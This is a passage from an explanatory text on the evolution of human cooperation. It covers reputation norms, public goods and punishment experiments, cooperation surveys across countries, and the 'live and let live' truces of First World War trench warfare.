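In *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024), Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi worked out how accurate the observers have to be. In a group of 50 with the same cost and benefit, direct reciprocity still needs a continuation probability δ above 1/3. If observers misread 10% of actions, indirect reciprocity needs a δ of only about 0.014. If they misread 35%, no δ is high enough. In simulations with a δ of 0.5, cooperation evolved only under indirect reciprocity, but with a δ of 0.99, direct reciprocity produced more cooperation than indirect reciprocity did.

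### Why refusing a freeloader hurts the person who refuses

Nowak and Sigmund recognised a flaw in image scoring. Ana lowers her own score when she refuses Dan, because the score does not record whom she refused. Helping Dan costs her the same as helping Cleo and improves her score by the same amount, so if she cares only about her own payoff, she has no reason to treat them differently. She should help both if a better score is worth more than c to her, and neither if it is worth less. But if nobody discriminates, freeloaders lose nothing by having a bad score.

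The economist Robert Sugden had already proposed a rule that avoids this. Under his standing rule, everyone begins in good standing and loses it by refusing to help someone in good standing. Refusing a person in bad standing does no harm. The table follows four encounters in which everyone begins with a good reputation, Dan refuses Cleo, and the others follow the rule in use:

| Encounter | Image scoring | Standing |
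|---|---|---|
| Dan can help Cleo | He refuses and becomes bad | He refuses and becomes bad |
| Ana can help Dan | She refuses and becomes bad | She refuses and stays good |
| Ben can help Ana | He refuses and becomes bad | He helps and stays good |
| Cleo can help Ben | She refuses and becomes bad | She helps and stays good |

One act of freeloading leaves all four people with bad reputations under image scoring. Under the standing rule, only Dan gets a bad reputation, and he can repair it by helping somebody in good standing.

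The theoretical biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for norms that keep cooperation stable when people make mistakes, and found eight, known as the leading eight. Under all of them, helping a good person earns a good reputation, refusing a good person earns a bad one, and a good person who refuses a bad one stays good. The norms differ in the reputation they assign to a good person who helps a bad one, a bad person who helps a bad one, and a bad person who refuses a bad one. Each of the three can be good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. Under stern judging, for instance, anyone who helps a bad person gets a bad reputation, while under simple standing the helper gets a good one.

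*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) has since given a complete account of which norms are evolutionarily stable when people make mistakes but share the same opinion of each person, and it reproduces the leading eight norms.

### Whether people reward those who help others

Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski published the first laboratory test in 2000 as *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*. They put 80 Swiss students into groups of ten and gave each student a pseudonym. In each of six rounds, every student had one chance to give 2 francs so that another student would receive 4. The donor could see all the recipient's earlier decisions, and the students knew that the recipient could never repay them. In seven of the eight groups, students who received money had helped others more often, on average, than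 those who received nothing.

That result fits standing as well as image scoring, since both predict more help for people who have helped. To tell them apart, Milinski and colleagues later planted a player in each group who always refused to help. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) reports that students who refused this player then lost help from others almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. The students seemed to expect this, because they compensated by refusing other people less often.

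Milinski thinks people may avoid standing because it demands too much information. To judge whether Ana was right to refuse Dan, Ben has to know whether Dan was right to refuse the person before, and so on back. If he doesn't know about one of those earlier encounters, he may be unable to decide. If he only counts favours and refusals, someone with a score of +15 remains a good prospect even if Ben has missed a few encounters.

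In other experiments, people were more attentive to context. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026) cites one in which people could pay a little to learn whom a recipient had helped or refused. Among those who helped conditionally, about twice as many relied only on the record of whether the recipient had helped as used both kinds of information. In another experiment, people looked into the reasons for a refusal and were more willing to help someone who had refused a freeloader.

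In one experiment, 604 people in Japan rated imaginary donors from 0 to 100. They judged a donor who had refused a helpful person more harshly than one who had refused an unhelpful person. So people understand justified refusals, at least when they are shown how the refused person had behaved. But this takes less effort than following a chain of refusals through a group, and no money depended on the ratings.

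### Helping when nobody will know

In Wedekind and Milinski's game, a student who helped a generous recipient may have been rewarding generosity or building a good record. Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, separated the two motives. Eighty students in Zurich played 80 rounds in groups of 16, with new random pairs each round. A student who helped gave up 6 points, and the recipient gained 15. Half of the students had a public record, which showed later donors how many of their last five chances to help they had taken. After 40 rounds, the two halves swapped. Students whose records were private could see other people's records but could not gain a reputation by helping.

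The students helped this often:

| | Recipient's record is public | Recipient's record is private |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor's record is public** | 74% | 69% |
| **Donor's record is private** | 37% | 32% |

Donors whose own records were private still helped more when the recipient had a better record, so they were rewarding past help with nothing to gain from it. Some may have wanted to look good to the experimenters, who could see everything. But donors helped twice as often when they could build a reputation, so much of the help was strategic.

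Students who had helped in four of their last five chances earned more than those who had helped every time, about 2.4 points a round compared with 1.9, after subtracting the cost of keeping up that record. Many students kept their public record at four out of five. Twenty of the 80 students helped only when their record was public, and 12 of those 20 showed no clear preference for helpful recipients.

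Students who helped much more when their record was public, but gave little weight to the recipient's record, earned 1.23 times the average in their session. Students who rewarded good records and cared little about their own earned 0.69 times the average. If people copied the highest earners, the first strategy would spread until nobody rewarded a good record, and nobody would then have a reason to build one. Engelmann and Fischbacher saw this as evidence against image scoring as an explanation of how indirect reciprocity evolved. The game did not test standing, because a public record did not show whom its owner had refused.

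### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa's analysis assumes that everyone has the same opinion of each person. In reality, people see different encounters and sometimes misread them. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes how a disagreement about one person leads to disagreements about others. Suppose Dan helps Ana, but Ben mistakenly thinks Dan refused. Ben later refuses to help Dan, which seems justified to Ben but not to Ana. She now considers Ben bad and refuses to help him. Cleo missed Ben's refusal and still thinks well of him, so she now considers Ana bad.

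Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, found that most of the leading eight are no longer stable when observers make such errors. Even when one of them does evolve, frequent errors can reduce cooperation considerably.

Stern judging shows how badly this can go. Suppose people form their opinions independently, and each thinks well of a fraction g of the others. A donor helps only those the donor considers good. An observer who uses stern judging approves if both of them consider the recipient good, which has probability g², or if both consider the recipient bad, which has probability (1 − g)². The level of approval therefore settles where

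g = g² + (1 − g)².

The solutions for the approval rate are 1 and 1/2. Even rare mistakes rule out the first, because any small shortfall below 1 roughly doubles with each new round of judgements, and approval ends up at 1/2. A freeloader who refuses everyone wins approval whenever the observer considers the recipient bad, which is also half the time. Helpers and freeloaders then have equally good reputations, so freeloaders do better because they receive as much help and give none.

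Simple standing works better, because observers disapprove only when a donor refuses someone they consider good. If 2% of judgements are wrong, conditional helpers have a good reputation with 87.5% of the others, freeloaders with only 14%, and people who help everybody with 98%. When the benefit of help is twice its cost, this better reputation leaves unconditional helpers slightly better off than conditional helpers, so they could spread and allow freeloaders to invade, as can happen under tit for tat.

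Gossip can bring people's opinions of one another back into agreement. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) models a population divided into groups whose members share their opinions. As the number of groups rises, the average reputation falls quickly. Under stern judging, it can fall low enough for defectors to invade, though the population can tolerate more groups if people deal mainly with members of their own. Under simple standing, cooperation resists defectors however many groups there are.

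People act on gossip. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites a 2007 experiment by Ralf Sommerfeld and colleagues in which gossip could replace direct observation. *Direct and indirect reciprocity among individuals and groups* (Romano, Saral and Wu, 2021) reviews studies in which people treated strangers more generously when someone might gossip about them. A study of daily life found that people who heard good things about someone were more inclined to help that person later. Even inaccurate gossip can increase trust among strangers, because people worry about what others might say, but gossip has to be reasonably accurate to help people identify freeloaders.

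*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* finds that cooperation can be stable if people keep a graded score of each other instead of sorting everyone into good and bad. One mistake about what someone did then seldom changes how others treat that person, which supports Milinski's explanation of why people count favours and refusals.

### Freeloaders who change their names

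A bad record restrains freeloaders only as long as others can connect it to them. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) describe a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out, she moved on to other groups with new false stories, the last of which was that she was dying of AIDS.

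In one model, players meet at random each round, and everyone can see every name's full record. Helping lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so each gains 1 when both help. If names are permanent, players can cooperate with newcomers and defect against anyone who misbehaved in the previous round. But when players can change names freely, someone can defect, take a new name and have others cooperate with them as a newcomer in the next round.

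Everyone could instead agree to stop cooperating permanently if anyone defects even once. In theory this deters people from defecting and then changing their names, but one typing error or one malicious player would end all cooperation.

The practical alternative is for newcomers to cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them. Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round and are replaced. Defecting against a cooperative partner gains a player 1 point. To cancel this gain, established players must defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. A newcomer then earns slightly less than 0 points on average in the first round, while an established player earns about 1.06. A player who starts again under a new name therefore loses about 1.11 points. Because the chance of staying for another round is nine in ten, the expected loss is 1 point, which equals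 the gain from defecting.

These dues lower everyone's average payoff from 1 to about 0.95 a round, or to 0.89 if a fifth of the players leave each round. Honest newcomers bear the loss. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no other equilibrium does significantly better. Some distrust of strangers is therefore unavoidable when players can change their names freely, at least if they care only about their own payoffs.

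Online traders had similar customs. Players of the card game Magic who arranged trades over the internet expected whoever lacked a reputation to send their cards first. Sellers on the auction site eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping the goods, but ship to an established buyer at once. eBay's feedback records were not fully reliable, because users hesitated to leave a negative comment for fear of getting one back.

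An entry fee could replace the dues and let members trust newcomers immediately, but a fee large enough to deter a rich freeloader may keep out honest people with little money. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person one free, irreplaceable pseudonym for each community. An intermediary would check that nobody received two, and encryption could prevent it from learning which pseudonym belonged to whom. Members could then welcome newcomers with these pseudonyms and refuse to cooperate with anyone else. A freeloader could still start afresh in another community, so Friedman and Resnick suggested treating related support groups as one community, where someone caught lying in one group would keep the same pseudonym and record in the others.

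## Group experiments with freeloaders

A donor in a reputation experiment can refuse to help a freeloader without hurting anyone else, but people who share a benefit rarely can. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan share a house, and Dan never cleans the kitchen. Ana can retaliate by not cleaning it either, but then Ben and Cleo also have to cook in the mess. Economists study this problem with the public goods game, in which the experimenter multiplies the players' contributions and divides the result equally among all players, including those who gave nothing.

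### Twenty tokens each

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used a version that has become standard. Each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. Every token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 between them. If each player contributes either everything or nothing, they earn the following:

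| Number who contribute | Each contributor earns | Each freeloader earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

A player earns 12 tokens more by keeping all 20 than by contributing them, whatever the others do. But each player earns 32 tokens if all four contribute everything and only 20 if nobody contributes.

### Why tit for tat loses its force

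Suppose Dan keeps his tokens while the others contribute, and Ana retaliates in the next round by keeping hers. Dan then gets 8 fewer tokens, but so do Ben and Cleo. They may not know why she stopped, and if they are also playing tit for tat, they now have another reason to stop. In a two-person game, withholding help hurts only the person who defected. *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem* contrasts the success of tit for tat in two-person experiments with the results of many public goods experiments.

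In theory, retaliation can still deter freeloaders. If the other three play grim trigger, Dan gains 12 tokens by freeloading once and then loses 12 in every later round, so he does best to contribute if δ is at least 1/2. That is the same threshold as for two players with Axelrod's payoffs. But a single mistake ends cooperation for the whole group, and larger groups make more mistakes. If each player makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, a pair plays 98% of rounds without one, a group of ten 90% and a group of forty 67%.

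The group could instead tolerate one freeloader, since the three contributors would each earn 24 tokens, still more than 20. But each of the four members would then prefer to be the freeloader.

*Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* examines a rule that recovers from mistakes. Players contribute only if everyone or no one contributed in the previous round. After one person's mistake, they all stop for a round and then start again, much as two players do under win-stay, lose-shift. The rule also has a similar weakness. If Dan never contributes, the others contribute every second round, and he earns 44 and 20 in alternate rounds. He averages 32, the same as he would earn by cooperating, while the others average 22.

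### Boyd and Richerson's model

In 1988 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled a group version of tit for tat. Players contribute in the first round and continue as long as enough group members contributed in the previous round. As in pairs, this strategy can be stable once it is common, but it is much harder to establish in a group because a reciprocator needs several others at once.

Suppose that reciprocators are rare in the standard game, but each of the other three members of a reciprocator's group has a one-in-ten chance of being one too, perhaps because relatives live near one another. Reciprocators contribute in the first round and stop unless everybody else contributes. In the first round, a reciprocator expects to earn 9.6 tokens less than a freeloader in a group of freeloaders. Cooperation continues only if all three others are reciprocators, and each later round then brings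 a gain of 12 tokens. The chance of this is one in 1,000, so the expected gain is 0.012 tokens a round, and the reciprocator needs 800 more rounds to recover the first-round loss.

The table gives the number of rounds needed to break even in groups of different sizes if contributions always grow by a factor of 1.6:

| Group size | Members independent of one another | Reciprocators clustered |
|---|---|---|
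| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 801 | 177 |
| 10 | more than a billion | about 56,400 |

The middle column uses Boyd and Richerson's assumption that each member is a separate draw. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, point out that this is unrealistic because if Ana and Ben have inherited the same trait from a common ancestor, Cleo probably has too. The last column uses their formula for bands whose members come from the same larger language group, which makes groups full of reciprocators less rare.

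A more tolerant rule also helps. If reciprocators in a group of four keep contributing when only three members do, the number of rounds needed falls from 177 to 45. But tolerant reciprocators let freeloaders survive alongside them. In Boyd and colleagues' model, tolerant reciprocators end up as a minority among people who never contribute, and even this requires small groups and fairly high relatedness. When a contribution creates only twice as much benefit as the contributor gives up, no number of rounds is enough to establish a rule of continuing when only a quarter of the group contributes, because contributors lose in every round when fewer than half take part.

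This is a model of how cooperation could begin in a population where nobody reciprocates. People in laboratory experiments already have habits of reciprocating, so the experiments can start from conditions more favourable to cooperation.

### Why contributions fall

In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr tested whether people contribute more to a group when others do. They asked 44 students how many of their 20 tokens they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three members of their group. The answers were binding for one randomly chosen member of each group, so students could lose money by exaggerating their generosity. Half of the students were conditional cooperators, whose contributions rose with those of the others. Another 30% contributed nothing whatever the others did. A further 14% gave more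 as the others' average rose to about half of the tokens, then gave less as it rose further.

Freeloaders in such a mixed group lead the others to give less. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each contribute 12 tokens in the first round, then match the average of what the other three members gave in the previous round. Dan gives nothing. In the second round, Ana gives 8, the average of 12, 12 and 0, and so do Ben and Cleo.

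Contributions also fall without any freeloaders if people give slightly less than the others. The second row of this table shows four players who each give 90% of what the others gave on average:

| Contribution in round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three exact matchers and one freeloader | 12 | 8 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Four people who give 90% | 12 | 10.8 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 4.6 |

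In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2009), Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that this wish to give a little less than others drives the decline. A group can therefore end up with almost everyone freeloading, even though most members were willing to contribute at first.

Contributions consistently fall over the rounds. Fehr and Gächter cite a review of 12 experiments in which people contributed 40–60% of their tokens in the early rounds, but 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the last round. Fiala and Suetens (2017), in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, found that contributions averaged 40% over all rounds in 71 studies where groups stayed together.

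Fiala and Suetens found that, after allowing for other features of the experiments, players contributed about 6 percentage points more when they could see what each group member had contributed, and 12 points less when they could see what each had earned. Freeloaders earn the most in their group, so seeing earnings may tempt others to imitate them. These figures come from comparing separate experiments, though, and only about one in nine showed individual earnings.

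### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter let players punish a freeloader without hurting everyone else. After each round, players saw what the others had contributed and could assign them punishment points. Each point reduced the recipient's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4, and ten cost 30.

The 112 participants played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, some starting with one and some with the other. In some sessions, groups of four stayed together, and in others the computer formed new groups every round. Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were as follows:

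| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New groups each round** | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| **Same group throughout** | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment and dropped as soon as they removed it. In groups that stayed together, 82.5% of people contributed everything in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it.

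Players mainly punished those who gave little. In those groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which took away about two-thirds of that round's earnings. People who gave more than average received few points. Players could not build individual reputations even when their group stayed together, because the screen showed the others' contributions in a new random order each time.

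### Who pays for punishment

Suppose Dan freeloads, earns 44 tokens and gets one point from each of the others. He keeps 30.8, slightly less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing. Ana, Ben and Cleo pay 1 token each, and each gains 8 tokens in the next round if Dan starts to contribute. But Ana would gain the same 8 tokens if somebody else paid. If she leaves it to Ben and Cleo and they still give only one point each, Dan keeps 35.2 and still profits from freeloading.

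Theorists call this the second-order free-rider problem. People who contribute but never punish do better than those who do both, so selection or imitation should gradually remove the punishers and allow ordinary freeloading to return. In the last round, or among people who will not meet again, a selfish player has no reason to punish.

Many people punish anyway. *Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) reports a larger experiment in which 240 students never met the same person twice. About 84% of them punished at least once in six rounds, and in most cases someone who had given more than average punished someone who had given less. Anger is a likely reason, since the 1999 paper reports that freeloading makes cooperators angry, and angrier the less the freeloader gives. This fits Frank's argument that emotions can make a threat credible when carrying it out brings no profit.

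A group may not need many people angry enough to punish freeloaders. Fehr and Gächter describe a model by Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which some players care about fairness. A few selfish players can prevent even a fair-minded majority from cooperating if nobody can punish them. When punishment is possible, a fair-minded minority can make everyone contribute, and the punishers then rarely have to pay to punish anyone. Boyd and colleagues suggest that punishers can also limit their losses by acting only when enough others will join in. They think this kind of punishment explains widespread human cooperation better than withholding help does.

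As in the experiment where pairs could pay to punish, higher contributions do not always mean higher earnings. In 2008 Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds and found that punishment raised average earnings only in the longer games, where groups had many rounds to benefit from the cooperation they had paid for.

### Punishing the people who contribute

Fehr and Gächter's participants were students in Zurich, and students elsewhere do not always behave the same way. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran comparable experiments with students in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). Participants punished freeloaders in every city, but in some they also frequently punished people who had contributed more than the punishers did, which the researchers called antisocial punishment.

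When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025) note in *Global Evidence on Cooperation* that antisocial punishment was most common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law. With at most two cities per country, it is hard to say which of these matters, or whether something else explains both.

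Revenge is one plausible motive for punishing contributors. Players did not learn who had punished them, but a freeloader could guess that it was someone who had contributed a lot. Others may resent generous players for making them look stingy. Such punishment undermines the idea that punishment by individuals reliably supports cooperation, because contributors who expect to be punished have another reason to stop contributing.

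### Excluding a freeloader

Instead of fining Dan, the others could throw him out. Three contributors produce 96 tokens. If these can be divided among three people instead of four, each gets 32 instead of 24, so throwing Dan out benefits the people who do it. Ana then has no reason to leave the job to others, so the second-order problem largely disappears.

In 2005 Matthias Cinyabuguma, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman let members of a group vote to expel one another. Expelled players continued in a separate group, with less money to contribute. Contributions rose to nearly 100% of what people had, and groups earned considerably more than they did without expulsion. David Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen had earlier shown in a theoretical model that even purely selfish players who know how many rounds a game has could use exclusion to keep cooperation going until the last round.

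Exclusion only works for benefits that a group can keep from outsiders. Housemates can ask Dan to move out, and a fishing cooperative can refuse to share its boat, but nobody can exclude a polluter from cleaner air. Expelling members can also hurt a group that needs them. If each token returned 0.4 to every member however many there were, as with a street light, the other three would still get 24 tokens each after removing Dan, so they would gain only if the threat of removal made him contribute.

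### Whether people punish like this outside the laboratory

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012) that researchers had read too much into punishment experiments. He accepted that people will pay to punish when an experimenter lets them, but he found little evidence that individuals making sacrifices to punish others sustains cooperation in everyday life. In the small societies that anthropologists have described, people mostly gossip about freeloaders, mock them or avoid them, which requires little sacrifice. When they use harsher measures, they usually agree on them first, so no one person bears the burden or faces revenge alone.

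Fehr and Gächter's own examples differ in how much the punishers risked or gave up. During the American petrol shortage of 1979, drivers fought people who jumped the queue, at some risk to themselves and with little chance of meeting them again. During the British miners' strike of 1984, communities shunned the men who kept working, boycotted shops associated with them and expelled them from football teams and choirs. This punishment was severe, but the community carried it out together, and each neighbour gave up little.

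Gächter replied to Guala that punishment should be rare wherever it works. If Dan expects the others to punish him, he contributes and they never have to, so an observer might live with the group for months without seeing anyone give something up to punish a freeloader. Gächter is right that this rarity proves little, but his argument also makes his position hard to test by observation, because a village where people cooperate to avoid punishment looks much like one where nobody would ever punish.

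Researchers can get round this by staging an offence. In 2014 Loukas Balafoutas, Nikos Nikiforakis and Bettina Rockenbach published a field experiment in which actors littered in front of strangers. Some bystanders rebuked the litterer directly. When the litterer also needed help, bystanders could punish by withholding it, and direct rebukes became less common. So people confront strangers over broken norms, but many prefer a safer way to punish when they have one. A rebuke for littering is also much milder than taking away two-thirds of someone's earnings, so the experiment only partly answers Guala's doubts about costly punishment.

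### One decision in 125 countries

Most of these experiments used students, often in rich countries. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2026), in *Homo cooperans*, a study published in *Science*, instead put one simple decision to representative samples of people in 125 countries. An interviewer matched each participant with an unknown person from the same country. In the United States version, each chose between receiving $100 and receiving $70. If both chose $70, the researchers would also donate $400 to fight global warming:

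| | Other person takes $100 | Other person takes $70 |
|---|---|---|
| **You take $100** | You get $100, no donation | You get $100, no donation |
| **You take $70** | You get $70, no donation | You get $70, and $400 goes to charity |

A person who cares only about money takes $100. The game differs from a prisoner's dilemma because one player's choice never changes how much money the other receives. It is closer to a public goods game with two contributors and a benefit that goes mostly to distant strangers. The game has only one round, so nobody can repay or punish anyone.

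*Homo cooperans* covers 101,123 people, and about two-thirds of them chose the smaller amount. The University of Bonn (2026) puts the figure at 69%. The 2025 paper by Andre and colleagues, which used about half of the sample, found that more than 50% of people cooperated in 121 of the 125 countries. The rate ranged from 28% in Egypt to 91–92% in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan.

People also guessed how many of 100 others in their country would take $70, and on average they guessed too low. These guesses matter because cooperation is worthwhile only if the other person cooperates too. Someone who expects 69% of people to take $70 gives up $30 for an average donation of 0.69 × $400 = $276, which is worthwhile if they value a donated dollar at more than about 11 cents of their own money. If they expect only 40% to cooperate, the threshold rises to about 19 cents. People who expected more cooperation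 were more likely to cooperate themselves. Half of the sample received a short piece of information beforehand that made their guesses more accurate, and this increased cooperation. Many people outside the laboratory therefore also seem to be conditional cooperators.

The 69% might have been lower with real money at stake. In 114 countries the decision could count, but the researchers would pay only a tenth of the participants in one of those countries. The chance of actually giving up $30 was about 1 in 1,140, so the expected loss was less than 3 cents. In the other 11 countries the choice was hypothetical. The game also measures concern about the climate, not just willingness to cooperate, since someone who doubts that the charity does any good should take $100 whatever the other person does.

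Some evidence suggests that the country figures mean more than that. Countries with higher rates also had more blood donors and higher COVID-19 vaccination rates. But the figures were unrelated to country scores from a review of more than 1,500 earlier cooperation experiments, whose designs varied widely.

### From two people to many

If 69% of people cooperate, two strangers will both cooperate 48% of the time. If the donation had required everyone in a larger group to take the smaller amount, a group of four would have succeeded 23% of the time and a group of ten 2%. This is an extreme case, since most shared projects can survive a few freeloaders, but it shows how a fairly cooperative population can still fail at joint tasks.

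Larger groups do not always cooperate less. Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, found that larger groups cooperated more in a public goods game and less in a prisoner's dilemma with many players. A likely reason is that group size changes the return on a contribution. If each token contributed returns 0.4 to every member, it produces 1.6 tokens in total in a group of four and 16 in a group of forty. If it always produces 1.6 in total, a contributor in a group of forty gets back only 0.04. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* kept the total return fixed in this way and found less cooperation in groups of 20 than in groups of 4, but groups of 40 did not show the same drop. Those experiments lasted one round, so they show how size affects people's first decision but not whether people can keep cooperation going.

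Van Lange and Bergmann argue that pairs have three advantages over groups: reciprocity, empathy and psychological safety. If Dan is Ana's only partner, her response affects him alone and he knows what prompted it. She also has only one person's needs to notice, and she can raise a complaint in private. They think relations between groups are even more fragile, because people tend to mistrust outsiders from the start and favour their own side. The other group sees this favouritism, which gives it real evidence for its mistrust. Their paper synthesises earlier research and does not measure how much each advantage contributes.

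Reciprocity can weaken as a group grows, even when its members interact in pairs. In *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, participants played a prisoner's dilemma with one random member of a changing group, and could sometimes exclude that partner. They copied the partner's previous choice 70% of the time, but less often as the group grew. They still cooperated more in larger groups, so something besides reciprocity must have encouraged them to cooperate.

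One-to-one interactions can also help a large group if people use them to respond to how others behave in the group. In *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016), groups of about 39 people played a public goods game. After each round, everyone also played a prisoner's dilemma with two neighbours. People cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the group, and low contributors gave more after both neighbours had defected against them. When players could not see what their neighbours had contributed, they could not direct their retaliation at low contributors, and contributions to the group fell sharply. Seeing neighbours' contributions made the same difference in a game with 1,000 people, although each of them still dealt directly with only two others.

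## Reciprocity in wartime, food sharing, lending and file sharing

Soldiers, hunters and borrowers can lose far more than players in laboratory games if someone lets them down, and many of them deal with the same people for months or years. Researchers can observe them to find out whether people still reciprocate when the stakes are high and they have a long history together. But researchers can't control people's motives or alternatives. The payoffs are uncertain too, so researchers sometimes disagree about whether the people they study face a dilemma.

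### Truces in the trenches

In the First World War, Allied and German soldiers faced each other along about five hundred miles of trenches. In many places they avoided killing each other between battles. The sociologist Tony Ashworth documented this "live and let live" system in 1980, using diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod drew on Ashworth's research to argue that the soldiers were in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

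Axelrod treated opposing battalions of about a thousand men, 100 to 400 yards apart, as the players. Soldiers defected by shooting to kill and cooperated by shooting to miss. Axelrod reasoned that each battalion gained by doing damage whether or not the other side held back, because a weakened enemy would be less dangerous if commanders later ordered an attack. Both still preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing. The trenches kept the same battalions facing each other long enough to retaliate, whereas in a war of movement they would soon have separated.

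Some truces began at mealtimes, when both sides were fetching their rations. Others began when it rained too heavily to fight and continued after the weather improved. Early in the war, soldiers also arranged truces by shouting or signalling, but the army court-martialled several of them, and open agreements became rare. Unspoken truces survived because each side could see what the other would do in return. One British soldier explained that nobody shelled the road behind the German lines, which was full of ration wagons, because "if you prevent your enemy from drawing his rations, his remedy is simple", meaning that the Germans would stop British rations too.

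Each side also showed that it could do harm if it chose to. German snipers fired at the same spot on a cottage wall until they cut a hole in it. In some sectors the artillery fired at the same target at the same time every day, which looked aggressive to headquarters but let the enemy predict when to keep clear. Battalions changed places with others behind the lines about every eight days. The departing men explained the local arrangements to their replacements, so a truce could outlast any particular soldier's stay.

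Gunners were a problem for truces because they were harder to hit than the infantry and so had less to gain. German infantrymen gave their own artillerymen any delicacies they could spare. Ashworth reported that soldiers also restrained the enemy's guns indirectly. They had their own gunners shell the opposing infantry, who then pressed the gunners on their side to stop firing.

When one side broke a truce, the other often fired back two or three times as much. If both sides had answered every shell with three, a single shell would have led to 3, then 9, 27 and 81. Axelrod suggested that such exchanges usually died out because many shots missed. If one shell in four does damage, and soldiers answer only damaging shells, with three of their own, each shell provokes 0.75 more on average. An exchange that begins with one shell then ends after an average of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 shells, including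 the first. If half the shells did damage, each would provoke 1.5 more on average, and the exchange could grow without limit.

The generals wanted to end the truces. Allied commanders expected Germany to run out of men first, so they thought even equal losses helped them. But they could not easily tell who was shooting to miss. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent headquarters a piece whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no man's land.

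Raids were much harder to fake, because a successful one produced prisoners and a failed one produced casualties. Headquarters ordered ten to two hundred men to enter the enemy's trenches and kill or capture soldiers. Afterwards, neither side knew when the next attack would come, and soldiers wanted revenge for dead friends. Headquarters could also order a raid in reply, so the men in the trenches could no longer let a conflict die down. British commanders had begun the raids partly to show the French that they were doing their share, but Axelrod concluded that the raids destroyed the truces by taking away the battalions' freedom to reciprocate.

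### Whether the soldiers were playing tit for tat

In *Methodology as ideology* (2008), the statistician Andrew Gelman rejects the premise of this account, arguing that soldiers who held their fire were immediately safer. If so, they had no temptation to defect and faced no prisoner's dilemma, and the truces were closer to by-product mutualism. Gelman wrote on the politics site Good Authority that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get the men to shoot. The political scientist Joanne Gowa had raised the same objection to the account in 1986.

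The answer depends partly on how long a round lasts. If the enemy shoots back within a minute, a soldier has an immediate reason to hold fire, even without thinking about later rounds. If retaliation comes the next day, it belongs to a later round, and Axelrod's account is more plausible. The answer also depends on how much one more enemy casualty would have helped a battalion in a later battle. Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, point out that Axelrod defended his ranking of the payoffs only briefly and informally.

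They also object that the soldiers did not behave like tit-for-tat players, because retaliation was too strong and breaches were common, whereas two tit-for-tat players should never defect. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about*, similarly argues that repeated attacks followed by limited retaliation do not fit an equilibrium of tit for tat. This is a good objection if the model assumes that players never make mistakes. If mistakes can happen, some breaches are inevitable, and a stray shell or an aggressive sniper could plausibly cause them. Plain tit for tat would have handled such accidents badly, though, so the soldiers must have had other ways of limiting the damage. A German once climbed onto the edge of his trench to apologise for a salvo and blame the Prussian artillery. Axelrod thought this showed real concern for the enemy, and that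 cooperation had changed what the soldiers wanted.

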